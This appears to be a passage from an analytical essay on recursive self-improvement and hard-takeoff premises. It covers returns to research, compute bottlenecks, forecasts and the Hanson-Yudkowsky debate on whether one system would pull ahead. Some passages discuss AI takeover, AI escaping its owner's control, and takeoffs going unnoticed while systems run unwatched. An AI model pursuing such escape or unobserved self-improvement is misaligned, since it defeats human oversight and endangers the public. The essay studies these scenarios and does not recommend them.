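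The main estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which compares growth in research effort with growth in software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last excludes values below 1, which would mean a slowdown.

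Chan and colleagues then calculate what would happen if AI research became fully automatic and nothing else held it back. Averaging the estimates for the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so k = 0.39 and each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

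The input λ = 1.40 is odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. In Jones's model, λ is at most 1 because researchers get in one another's way. If we set λ to 1 and keep the same ratio r ≈ 1.39, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. With λ still at 1, it takes about 14 months if r is 1.9 and just over three years if r is 1.2. So the acceleration doesn't depend on λ being above 1, but its timing is quite sensitive to r.

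Values of r below 1 change the timing much more. At r = 0.73, again with λ = 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would take about fifteen years, compared with less than two at r = 1.39. Someone who believes the lower figure should expect AI to improve slowly, but needn't expect it to stop improving.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analysed the same feedback loop in a 2025 report for Forethought and also co-wrote the 2026 assessment with others, including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The assessment relies on Ho and Whitfill's estimates, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

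### How reliable are the estimates?

Ho and Whitfill say that work on the question has used flawed data and models. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field. This count misses contributors from outside the field if the field is defined too narrowly, and includes people who didn't contribute if it is defined too broadly.

Software progress is also hard to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. Much of the progress that researchers attribute to better algorithms may come from better training data. Some inventions also help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but relatively small ones when they have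 little. Because software and computing power improved together, researchers may credit software with gains that required more computing power. Chan and colleagues expect this to make the estimates of r too high for a future in which computing power stays fixed or grows slowly.

Other errors make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main phase of training, such as better ways of using tools. They also treat making AI more intelligent as equivalent to running more copies of it. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, the model understates how much a more intelligent AI adds to research. Ord similarly notes that a model in which A is efficiency describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. He regards it as something like a lower bound, because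 the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent when that was the better option.

Doubling the number of AI researchers also may not double the amount of research they do. In an online forum discussion after the announcement of *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to philosophical sceptics that Davidson co-wrote, his co-author argued that copies of a single talented engineer could retrain and develop ideas of their own. By contrast, a company that keeps hiring from a limited pool ends up with less and less talented people. A critic replied that a company staffed entirely by copies would share all of that engineer's blind spots and become a "groupthink factory". Both agreed that a few copies would help roughly in proportion to their number. But full automation could involve millions of copies, and Chan and colleagues caution that the models may not apply to such large amounts of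 research labour.

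## How fast could self-improvement go?

According to the speed premise, AI will go from human level to far above it very quickly, which means within days for a hard takeoff in the strict sense. The time this takes depends on how much AI gains in each round of improvement and how long each round lasts. The returns to research affect the size of the gains, but we can't infer the length of a round from them.

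### Sandberg's seven limits

At a workshop on intelligence explosions, some participants expected self-improvement to outrun society's ability to adapt, while others thought it would be slow enough for several superintelligent agents to emerge. Sandberg later asked an email list what limits how fast intelligence can amplify itself, and suggested seven possibilities: economic growth, the availability of investment, the gathering of data (including by experiment), the complexity of software, the demand for hardware, bandwidth (how much data can move between parts of a system in a given time), and delays due to the speed of light.

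Loosemore and Goertzel replied to the whole list, but mainly to show that none of these limits would stop an AGI from climbing from 1H to 1,000H. They counted even a century-long climb as an explosion, so their replies can be correct without supporting the speed premise.

They argue that a working AGI prototype would attract enormous investment, because companies would want the profits, governments would fear coming second, and whole economies might turn to the task as if it were another Apollo programme. This is plausible, but turning money into chips, buildings and power stations takes time, and Apollo itself took eight years to put people on the Moon.

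Software complexity would limit self-improvement if even an AGI that understood its own design found its software too complicated to improve. Loosemore and Goertzel answer that it could develop faster hardware instead. An intelligence explosion could then still happen, but more slowly, because somebody has to manufacture the new chips. They also expect an AGI to program better than people, since it could connect directly to programming tools, but they say their case doesn't depend on this.

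Loosemore and Goertzel concede that limited hardware might make the explosion start slowly. People can copy an experienced AGI but not an experienced scientist, so the early pace depends on how many copies the available machines can run. If the first AGI needs a world-class supercomputer, they think the world could perhaps build hundreds of such machines, but probably not a million within a couple of years. Better AI would later help produce more hardware. They expect full speed from the start only if the first AGI needs much less computing power.

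So the replies on growth, investment, software complexity and hardware show at most that an explosion would happen, while those on bandwidth and the speed of light concern how fast it would be. Neurons exchange signals about once a millisecond, and electronic components are so much faster that a brain-like AGI could think about a thousand times faster before either limit mattered. Bandwidth might still restrict an AGI's working memory if every part of that memory had to connect to every other part, but the AGI could think faster in the meantime. Loosemore and Goertzel also think that AI research has enough separate problems for AGIs to work on them without waiting for one another.

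Today's AI systems already run on silicon, so they can't become a thousand times faster by switching from neurons to electronics after they reach human level. Faster thinking also shortens only the thinking part of the work.

### When one part of the work stays slow

The speed of experiments is the most serious of the seven limits. A silicon crystal takes time to grow, and a thousand researchers can't make it grow a thousand times as fast. Loosemore and Goertzel reply that a more intelligent researcher might not have to wait, because a clever experiment on a tiny sample could yield the same information sooner. They add that laboratories are short of good scientists, and that it would be a strange coincidence if laboratories had also reached the physical limit on the speed of experiments. They say companies complain that research staff are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow.

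This is a good argument that some acceleration is possible, but it doesn't tell us how much. A slow experiment may hardly matter while scientists are scarce and become the main obstacle once they are plentiful. Suppose that AI speeds up 80% of research time 100-fold and the other 20% not at all. A project that used to take 100 days now takes

80/100 + 20 = 20.8 days,

so the whole project goes only about 4.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would raise this only to 5. Computer scientists know the rule as Amdahl's law. The slow part now takes up 20 of the 20.8 days, so the best use of further AI labour is to look for ways to shorten it. Speeding up that part just tenfold would cut the project to 2.8 days, about 36 times as fast as before.

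Loosemore and Goertzel in effect assume that AI will keep finding such shortcuts. For a hard takeoff, it would have to find one for every slow step, because the whole process can't finish in a day if one unavoidable step takes a week.

Some evidence suggests that slow steps matter more as AI speeds up the rest. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottlenecks are moving towards physical experiments and validation. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) reports that the backlog was growing for nearly half of the scientists, and describes the result as a gap between what researchers can design or predict and what they can validate.

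The survey weakens Loosemore and Goertzel's point about companies' complaints, which dates from a time when thinking took more work. But a longer backlog of untested hypotheses doesn't prove that science is stuck, because AI makes hypotheses easy to produce and many of them may not be worth testing. The finding also matters less for AI software, where experiments run on computers, than for chips, where they often need a laboratory or factory.

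### The three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's 2025 paper for Forethought gives a more up-to-date account of the delays. It describes a feedback loop for each of the three things AI could improve.

- **Software.** AI improves the algorithms, data and other software used to make AI, and the better AI then improves them further. The main delay is the training of a new leading model, which takes about three months. Post-training enhancements, which improve a model after its main training run, take much less time.
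- **Chip technology.** AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines for making them. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks. Printing as many chips as already exist might take about a year, since NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips has been doubling every twelve months or so.
- **Chip production.** AI and robots build more chip factories, and do everything from mining the raw materials to running the finished plant. A new factory takes years to build.

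Even the software loop is slow compared with a hard takeoff. If every generation requires a three-month training run and doubles the AI's ability, a thousandfold gain takes ten generations, or two and a half years. If each generation brings a tenfold gain, it takes three generations, or nine months. The 49 generations in the example based on Chalmers's argument, each only 10% better than the last, would take about twelve years. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider a takeoff in minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because training takes time and computing power is limited. They add that even very aggressive assumptions in one model of takeoff speeds produce a takeoff lasting months.

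If algorithms became 100 times as efficient, a company could train the same model in about a day instead of three months. To get a better model, though, it would probably have to use part of the gain for more training. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats training time and fixed computing power as the two main obstacles to fast self-improvement. It concludes that both will slow progress but have plausible workarounds, so the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development might create dramatically more advanced ones within months.

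Developers might also update a model continually instead of training a new one. In September, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed this with three AI researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). According to Zhang (张), in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), Charlie O'Neill gave the example of Composer, a coding model from the company Cursor. Every five hours, Cursor tests the latest version internally and deploys it only if it has improved. The three researchers expected the time between new models to shrink from three months to a week, then a day and eventually an hour.

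Frequent updates can deliver small gains quickly, but so far they haven't replaced the long training run. O'Neill said that after hundreds of small updates, a model starts to lose general abilities it learned earlier. Beren Millidge said that further training of the same base model eventually stops helping, which is why developers train a new one.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also estimate how fast AI progress could conceivably become. They measure progress by effective compute, computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software. It has recently grown about tenfold a year, and they think it might eventually double every day, roughly 100 times the current pace. Part of their evidence is that some post-training enhancements take only a day to build and test. They also point out that fruit flies can double their numbers, and therefore their number of brains, in about a day. They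 admit that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software as a computer chip can, so the comparison is weak evidence about chip factories. An explosion that reached this speed only after years of acceleration would not be a hard takeoff.

The software loop is the fastest but the least likely to sustain an explosion by itself. Leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation, the paper puts the chance of accelerating progress at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops. In its "gradual" scenario, the first two loops are too weak, and the explosion starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 before becoming extremely fast. In the "bumpy" scenario, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, after which further acceleration requires better chips and more factories. Both scenarios would be intelligence explosions, but only the bumpy one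 would be fast from the start.

### Does scarce computing power block a software explosion?

A software explosion would take place on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Millions of AI researchers could think of new algorithms, but they would have to share those chips to test them. If progress requires these tests, adding researchers will soon stop helping.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, computing power and research labour are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of computing power caps research effort, however many researchers there are.

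Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies respond to such a change by using much more computing power per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

Their results depend on what counts as an input. The first specification uses the total computing power available for research, while the second uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models. Each of these experiments needs more computing power as the models grow, so cheaper chips don't necessarily make an experiment cheaper.

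| | Total research computing power | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Relation to labour | Strong substitutes | Almost perfect complements |
| Software explosion | Possible, if returns to research are high enough | Only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve |

The second estimate of σ is negative, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu find the condition in the bottom right cell implausible because, if it were true, human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI.

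Neither estimate is reliable, because there are only 27 observations and the companies' spending on research computing is mostly unknown. Whitfill and Wu assume that research computing was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that a company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. When they calculate the price of computing power differently, the first estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89, which they describe as qualitatively similar. But 0.89 is below 1, so taken literally it means that the two inputs are weak complements rather than strong substitutes.

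The second estimate is also somewhat at odds with recent experience. METR attributed most of Anthropic's roughly twofold acceleration to AI's help and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. If labour and experiments were perfect complements, so that extra labour was useless without extra experiments, AI could have caused this acceleration only by making more experiments possible. It may have done so to some extent, but perfect complementarity now looks unlikely.

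Tom Davidson had already answered an earlier form of the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI had argued that a software explosion would fizzle out early if σ were 0.7, a figure from a study of American manufacturing. Davidson worked out how fast software progress could become if the amount of AI labour were unlimited and computing power stayed fixed. If the two inputs have equal weight and σ is below 1, his model gives

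maximum speed = 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times today's.

For σ = 0.5, progress can at most double in speed. The maximum rises to about 5 times today's speed for σ = 0.7, about 30 times for 0.83, and about 100 times for 0.87. Whitfill and Wu's value of 0.89 would allow a roughly 300-fold acceleration. When σ is close to 1, a small error in σ therefore greatly changes the maximum speed.

Davidson thinks a maximum below 10 is implausible, and gives several reasons to expect AI research to be less constrained than manufacturing. The manufacturing estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas in an intelligence explosion it would change by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers more intelligent. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast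 if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one.

He also points out that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that more efficient algorithms don't increase their number. Davidson answers that the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms have not improved more slowly. This is a strong objection to perfect complementarity but a weaker one to a milder bottleneck, since the number of researchers has grown too.

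Davidson bases his view of the maximum speed largely on talking to AI researchers and thinking through what they could do with unlimited help, such as designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum, but he concludes that computing power probably won't block the early stages of a software explosion, though it could well stop it after software has improved a few thousandfold or more. The question was still open in late 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiments out of its model and defers them to future research.

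Data could also run short, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as a separate bottleneck. Forethought replies that better software lets developers get the same capabilities from less data as well as less computing power. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, describes a comparison of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 in which better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did. Most of the better data came from improved filtering and synthetic data, which AI researchers can produce without experts from other fields. If so, automated AI researchers could improve the data too, though they would need computing power to test it.

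### What forecasters mean by "fast"

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year. Several forecasters now expect a fast takeoff soon, but they define "fast" differently.

On November 27, 2026, Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) sums up their disagreement by comparing how likely each thinks it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the probability at about 20%, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

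In the discussion, Erdil put the probability of a software-only explosion that achieves about ten years of progress in six months at 10–20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate about as much as Erdil described. A date alone doesn't imply such a speed, because AI could also surpass every human expert before 2029 through two years of steady progress.

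*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes a slower scenario, in which AI researchers compress all the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year. Patel expects this to lead to AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

The table compares these forecasts with Davidson's from 2025. The third column is approximate and assumes that effective compute normally grows tenfold a year and that GPT-3 and GPT-6 are six years apart.

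| Forecaster | What counts as fast | Compared with the usual pace | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year, without new hardware | At least 5 times | 10–40%, with no date |
| Erdil | About ten years of progress in six months | 20 times | 10–20% within three years |
| Kokotajlo | About the same as Erdil | About 20 times | Over 50% |
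| Patel | The progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 in one year | About 6 times | Expected, with superintelligence by 2030 |

Every definition in the table allows the rise to take months, so someone could accept Kokotajlo's forecast and still reject a hard takeoff in the strict sense.

Other forecasts give a date but not a speed. Zhang reports that in the September discussion, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected AI to surpass top human experts at all computer-based intellectual work in three or four years. All three researchers found it credible that AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive within two years. By Amdahl's law, AI progress would not necessarily be ten times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. The takeover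 forecast is about when people might lose control, which could happen before AI is far above human level.

The shortest of these timelines for superintelligence comes from Cotra, who writes that a naive extrapolation implies it within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds. METR has observed one rough doubling of the pace, on well-specified tasks, which is too little to show whether the acceleration will compound. In March, Lambert (2026) argued in *Lossy self-improvement* that it won't. He expected AI tools to bring a year or more of rapid progress at the leading companies, but thought self-improvement, though real, would not lead to a fast takeoff.

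## Would one system pull ahead of all the others?

The single-system premise is that one system will rise to superintelligence and leave all others behind. A fast rise alone doesn't guarantee this, since many systems could rise at once.

Much of the argument about this premise goes back to late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter enormously. They disagreed most about how likely a single AI was to go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. Hanson still thought somebody should work on the possibility.

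### A company that keeps its tools to itself

Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps its main improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team showed an audience of computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands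 of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because his tools did too little to speed up their own improvement. They helped people but left their brains unchanged. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms changes the thing that makes the improvements. Today's AI companies are somewhere between these two cases, because their models help build better models but people still direct the work.

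### Chimpanzees and uranium

Yudkowsky's main historical example was the step from chimpanzees to humans. In *Surprised by Brains*, one of his posts in the debate, two observers at the dawn of humanity argue about what the new species might do. The sceptic says that chimpanzees share 95% of their genes with these "hominids", and expects them to be 95% as good at trading ideas. The believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than the chimpanzee's contributions could ever be worth. The believer was right. A few million years of separate evolution, a short time by biological standards, left humans in control of the planet and chimpanzees with no share in its economy.

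Yudkowsky admitted in the comments that the example of early humans was only an analogy and proved nothing. Another commenter explained that early humans kept their advantage because useful genes hardly ever cross from one species to another, so the new kind of brain could spread only as humans spread. Inventions, however, pass between groups of people through imitation and conversation. The example therefore supports the single-system premise only if AI projects are more like species than like groups of people.

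In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky argued that AI projects mostly wrote their own code and took little from one another, so a project that worked alone would lose far less than a country that stopped trading. This argument is much less convincing now. Developers around the world build language models on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and some release their models' weights for anyone to download.

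Yudkowsky added that even if AI systems did exchange improvements, people couldn't join in, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. This is a good reason to think AI systems as a group might leave humanity behind, but it doesn't show that one system would pull ahead of the rest.

His second example was Fermi's nuclear reactor. According to *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, another of his posts, Fermi had calculated that a pile of graphite and uranium would sustain a chain reaction at 57 layers but not at 56. By analogy, one AI project might look only slightly better than its rivals until it crosses such a threshold. Yudkowsky also thought that programmers with a deep insight into intelligence might gain a sudden advantage over those without it.

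A commenter objected that Fermi had a model precise enough to predict the critical layer, whereas Yudkowsky had nothing comparable for AI. The analogy has another gap, since a threshold explains why growth would start suddenly but not why one team would pull ahead. A second team that stacks 57 layers will get a reaction too, so the difference between the teams is the head start. The neutron level in Fermi's pile doubled every two minutes, so a pile that started an hour before an identical one would be 30 doublings ahead, or about a billion times as intense, if nothing else limited the reaction.

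### Who gained from earlier revolutions

Hanson relied on the history of economic growth. In the 2011 debate he named three events that each made growth a hundred or more times faster: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The first movers in farming and industry gained less than the first humans did.

- Humans displaced their rivals almost completely, because the two sides had little way to share or trade what they had.
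- Farming spread about half through farmers taking over new land, and half through their neighbours copying them and interbreeding with them.
- Industry gave some advantage to Edinburgh, one of the places where it began, and a larger one to northern Europe. But the early industrial regions needed one another's goods, and other places could copy them.

Hanson thought the advantage had shrunk mainly because information now leaks much more easily, partly thanks to shared standards. He expected this to continue with AI. According to a later summary of his views, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, innovations are typically tiny compared with the world economy, and the next great acceleration will probably take roughly a decade.

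Three events are too few to establish a trend, and Yudkowsky argued that farming and industry didn't belong in the comparison because neither changed the brain. Still, Hanson's history suggests what to look for. He listed conditions that affect the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap grows if past wins help a competitor win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if competitors can see what the others are doing or need one another's products.

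Yudkowsky accepted the whole list, and AI companies today meet some conditions that favor one system pulling ahead and some that work against it. Better models help a company build better ones. But the leading companies also depend on a few makers of chips and chip-making machines, and what those suppliers learn can benefit their other customers. A company that improves only its software, on chips it already has, depends on outsiders much less. The single-system premise is therefore more plausible for a software explosion than for one that needs new chips or factories.

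### Could a single insight be enough?

One of the deepest disagreements was over whether a system's quality depends on a few crucial choices. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) quotes a post in which Hanson recalled that, in nine years of AI research, he had never seen one reasonable choice of architecture (a system's overall design) do hugely better than another. He had found that getting many details right mattered far more.

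Open Philanthropy (2016) recorded his underlying reason. He thinks the brain consists of many different modules and that a single task may use a lot of them, so improving any one module will do little for the whole. For example, if a task takes equal time in each of ten modules, making one of them infinitely fast saves only a tenth of the time.

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists the evidence that might change Hanson's mind: examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system, and in particular important differences in architecture between the brains of humans and other primates. He and Yudkowsky therefore partly agreed on what the chimpanzee example would show if the facts were right. Yudkowsky thought a small change in design had produced a huge change in ability, but Hanson wanted evidence of that design change.

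The transformer is a fairly good candidate for a large innovation of this kind, although its advantage depends on training with a lot of computing power. It didn't give Google a decisive lead, because Google published it. One insight can put one system far ahead only if the insight is powerful and rivals neither learn it nor find it themselves before the system's rise is over.

Sandberg, whom Center on Long-Term Risk also quotes, points out that as knowledge grows, a project needs specialists in more and more fields. A small group therefore can't get far ahead in every field unless it hires them, and then it is no longer small. This is a strong objection to the idea that a few programmers could pull ahead of everyone else. It is a weaker objection to the idea that an AI could do so, if the AI can run thousands of copies of itself and give each a different speciality, though the copies might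 all share the same blind spots.

### How far would the system have to climb?

Towards the end of the debate, Hanson tried to estimate how much an AI would have to improve for Yudkowsky's claim to be true. As he understood the claim, an AI would go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in about a week. He measured ability by something like economic output, and guessed that the AI's ability would have to grow by a factor of more than 10²⁰. The world has about 10¹⁰ people, so an AI able to outcompete all of them would have to be roughly 10¹⁰ times as capable as one person, and he assumed that it would start far below one person.

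Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week didn't sound right to him either. He imagined some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it could build advanced nanotechnology, and further growth after that.

The starting point now looks larger than in the classic scenario, because today's leading developers are large companies with enormous numbers of chips. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of a typical local explosion, in which an AI and a small team begin with resources that are tiny on a global scale. *Foom & Doom 1* adds that the AI in the classic scenario needs very little computing power. If one of today's leading developers could run a million copies of an AI as capable as a person, and their abilities simply added up, the copies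 would start at 10⁶ on Hanson's scale. They would need about 13 doublings to reach 10¹⁰, compared with about 33 for a single copy.

The real climb would be longer, because a million copies of one researcher are unlikely to achieve a million times as much. But Hanson's objection is considerably weaker against an AI project at a large company than against one in a basement. J. Storrs Hall, another critic whom Center on Long-Term Risk cites, argued similarly that to pull ahead, an AI would have to improve faster than the whole world economy, and that it would do better to specialize and sell its services, as ambitious people do. Selling its services would make the AI part of the economy at first, but it could also make the AI powerful, since a program that millions of people install has already spread around the world.

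### Would it be alone, and would anyone notice?

Goertzel expects an intelligence explosion but doubts that it would begin with one isolated project. He and Loosemore use the name "Bruce Wayne" scenario for a lone inventor building an AGI in a garden shed. They think one person is unlikely to outpace teams working on similar projects, and that a team is unlikely to keep such a long and difficult project secret. They also expect governments to race each other once a prototype works, which would tend to produce several strong competitors.

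A commenter on *Semihard Takeoff* disputed Goertzel's other objection, that observers would probably notice an AGI's unusual activity. The commenter pointed out that AI systems often run for months without anyone watching them constantly. If an AI took off overnight, its makers might not find out until morning. They might also notice and do nothing, because they hoped to benefit. To stop a takeoff, observers who noticed it would also have to be able and willing to intervene.

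Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a slower rise would give the world time to stop the AI. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's usual description of a fast rise, "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Later in the debate, he said his argument would still hold if the rise took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

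He was right about secrecy, as many military projects have shown. But hiding a project from its rivals doesn't stop them from making the same discoveries a few months later.

Goertzel expects a semihard takeoff, which would take a few years and involve many people and institutions. He thinks an early AGI wouldn't have to scheme to become part of society, because companies and governments would push hard to use it for profit and prestige, and that once it was well established, nobody could feasibly get rid of it. This is an objection to the speed and isolation of a hard takeoff more than to the idea that one system would win. In his example of an AGI with a stronghold in a small country, one system still ends up far ahead, and the rest of the world holds back for fear of war.

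### How a lead depends on speed

How far ahead the leading system gets depends on how long its rise takes and how much later the nearest rival's rise begins. Suppose the rival starts three months later. If the rise takes two weeks, the leader finishes about eleven weeks before the rival starts. If it takes three years, the rival starts when only a twelfth of that time has passed.

We can calculate the gap for a thousandfold rise with a constant doubling time. Let L be the lead and T the length of the rise. If the rival follows the same curve L later, and L is no longer than T, the leader's ability when the rival starts is

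1,000^(L/T) times human level.

The table uses a lead of three months.

| Length of the rise | Leader's ability when the rival reaches human level |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1,000 times human level, reached 11 weeks earlier |
| Three months | 1,000 times |
| Six months | 32 times |
| One year | 5.6 times |
| Two years | 2.4 times |
| Three years | 1.8 times |

A two-year rise of the kind Yudkowsky allowed would leave the leader only 2.4 times as capable as a rival three months behind. That would be a large advantage in business, but far too small to leave everybody else behind. For his argument to work at that speed, the leader would need a much longer head start or a way to hold its rivals back.

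The calculation assumes steady exponential growth, but the leader benefits more if the growth rate itself increases. On the curve with k = 0.5 from the discussion of returns, stretched so that the thousandfold rise takes three years, the leader is only 1.2 times as capable as the rival when the rival starts, but about 13 times as capable when the leader finishes. The lead in time is still three months, but the last three months of the rise bring far more progress than the first three. A takeoff could therefore look like an even race for years and end with one system well ahead.

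In the strict sense, a hard takeoff lasts at most days, so a lead of even a few weeks would be enough for one system to pull ahead of all the others, provided nothing leaked during those days. The single-system premise therefore requires much less if the speed premise is true than if the rise takes years.

### Why is the lead hard to measure?

These examples assume a three-month lead, but the real gap between the leading laboratories is hard to measure. Epoch AI's finding that Claude models have uneven strengths suggests that a developer can be ahead in one ability and behind in another.

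Unreleased models are a bigger problem, because a takeoff would probably begin inside a laboratory. If the leader holds a model for three months before releasing it, a rival that matches it three months after release is six months behind. But rivals have unreleased models too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public one. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much research their AI does, but one measures the share of work that AI leads and the other the share of tasks it completes, so we can't tell from them which company is ahead.

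Leads could also grow if the leading companies became more secretive. They now sell access to their models and publish some of their research. A company that expected an intelligence explosion might stop doing both, and its rivals would then learn less from it.

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it studied only Anthropic, so the finding doesn't settle whether the gaps between developers are growing. If a leader three months ahead works at double speed for a year while its rival stays at the normal pace, its lead grows from three months of normal progress to fifteen. But if the rival's own AI gives it the same boost three months later, the lag in calendar time remains three months.

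### What counts as one system?

In the classic picture of a hard takeoff, one program rewrites itself, but at AI companies many agents already share the research work. If dozens of agents improved AI together and reached superintelligence in a day, it would be odd not to call this a hard takeoff merely because the work was spread across dozens of conversations.

A hard takeoff does not have to involve only one mind. In 2014, the Center on Long-Term Risk described a hard takeoff as one in which "a single computer or set of computers" rapidly becomes superintelligent.

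Defining one system as one model doesn't work either. A team might combine several models, say one that proposes experiments and another that checks the results, and still improve as a unit. Thousands of companies can also use the same model for opposing purposes. If it helped all of them improve their own AI equally, no one system would pull ahead, even though every copy of the model had the same weights.

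Ownership is a better guide to what counts as one system, because a company can usually share improvements among all its agents and withhold them from everyone else. But a system that had escaped its owner's control could still take off, and one company could own several projects that shared nothing. The best test is how far improvements spread. A group of agents counts as one system if each improvement quickly becomes available to the whole group, the agents work towards common ends, and outsiders get neither the improvements nor a say in how the group uses them. By this test, a hard takeoff doesn't require a single mind, model or legal owner.

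The test also fits the 2011 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, in which Yudkowsky summed up the question as whether the future would be highly centralized or highly decentralized. A thousand copies would be centralized if they were under common direction, but not if they competed with each other.

A group that begins as one system may not remain one. Yudkowsky mentioned, among the factors that other people emphasize, that successful competitors might split and diverge, as species do. If the copies in a winning group acquired different goals partway through its rise, they might begin to withhold discoveries from one another, producing several superintelligent systems with a common origin.

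A system that leaves all others behind would not necessarily rule them, either. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of the United States, which had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 but did not use it to destroy the Soviet Union. A superintelligence, or its owner, might show similar restraint. But AI could make surveillance and control so much easier that a monopoly on superintelligence would last much longer than the American one, even without an attack.

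## How could a Singularity happen without a hard takeoff?

A Singularity in the broad sense could also come from decades of progress in many technologies, from a large population of copied or enhanced human minds, or from automation that spreads through the whole economy. The broad claim is easier to satisfy because none of these routes requires a rise within days or a single winner, though each depends on demanding premises.

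| Route | What it needs in place of speed and a single system |
|---|---|
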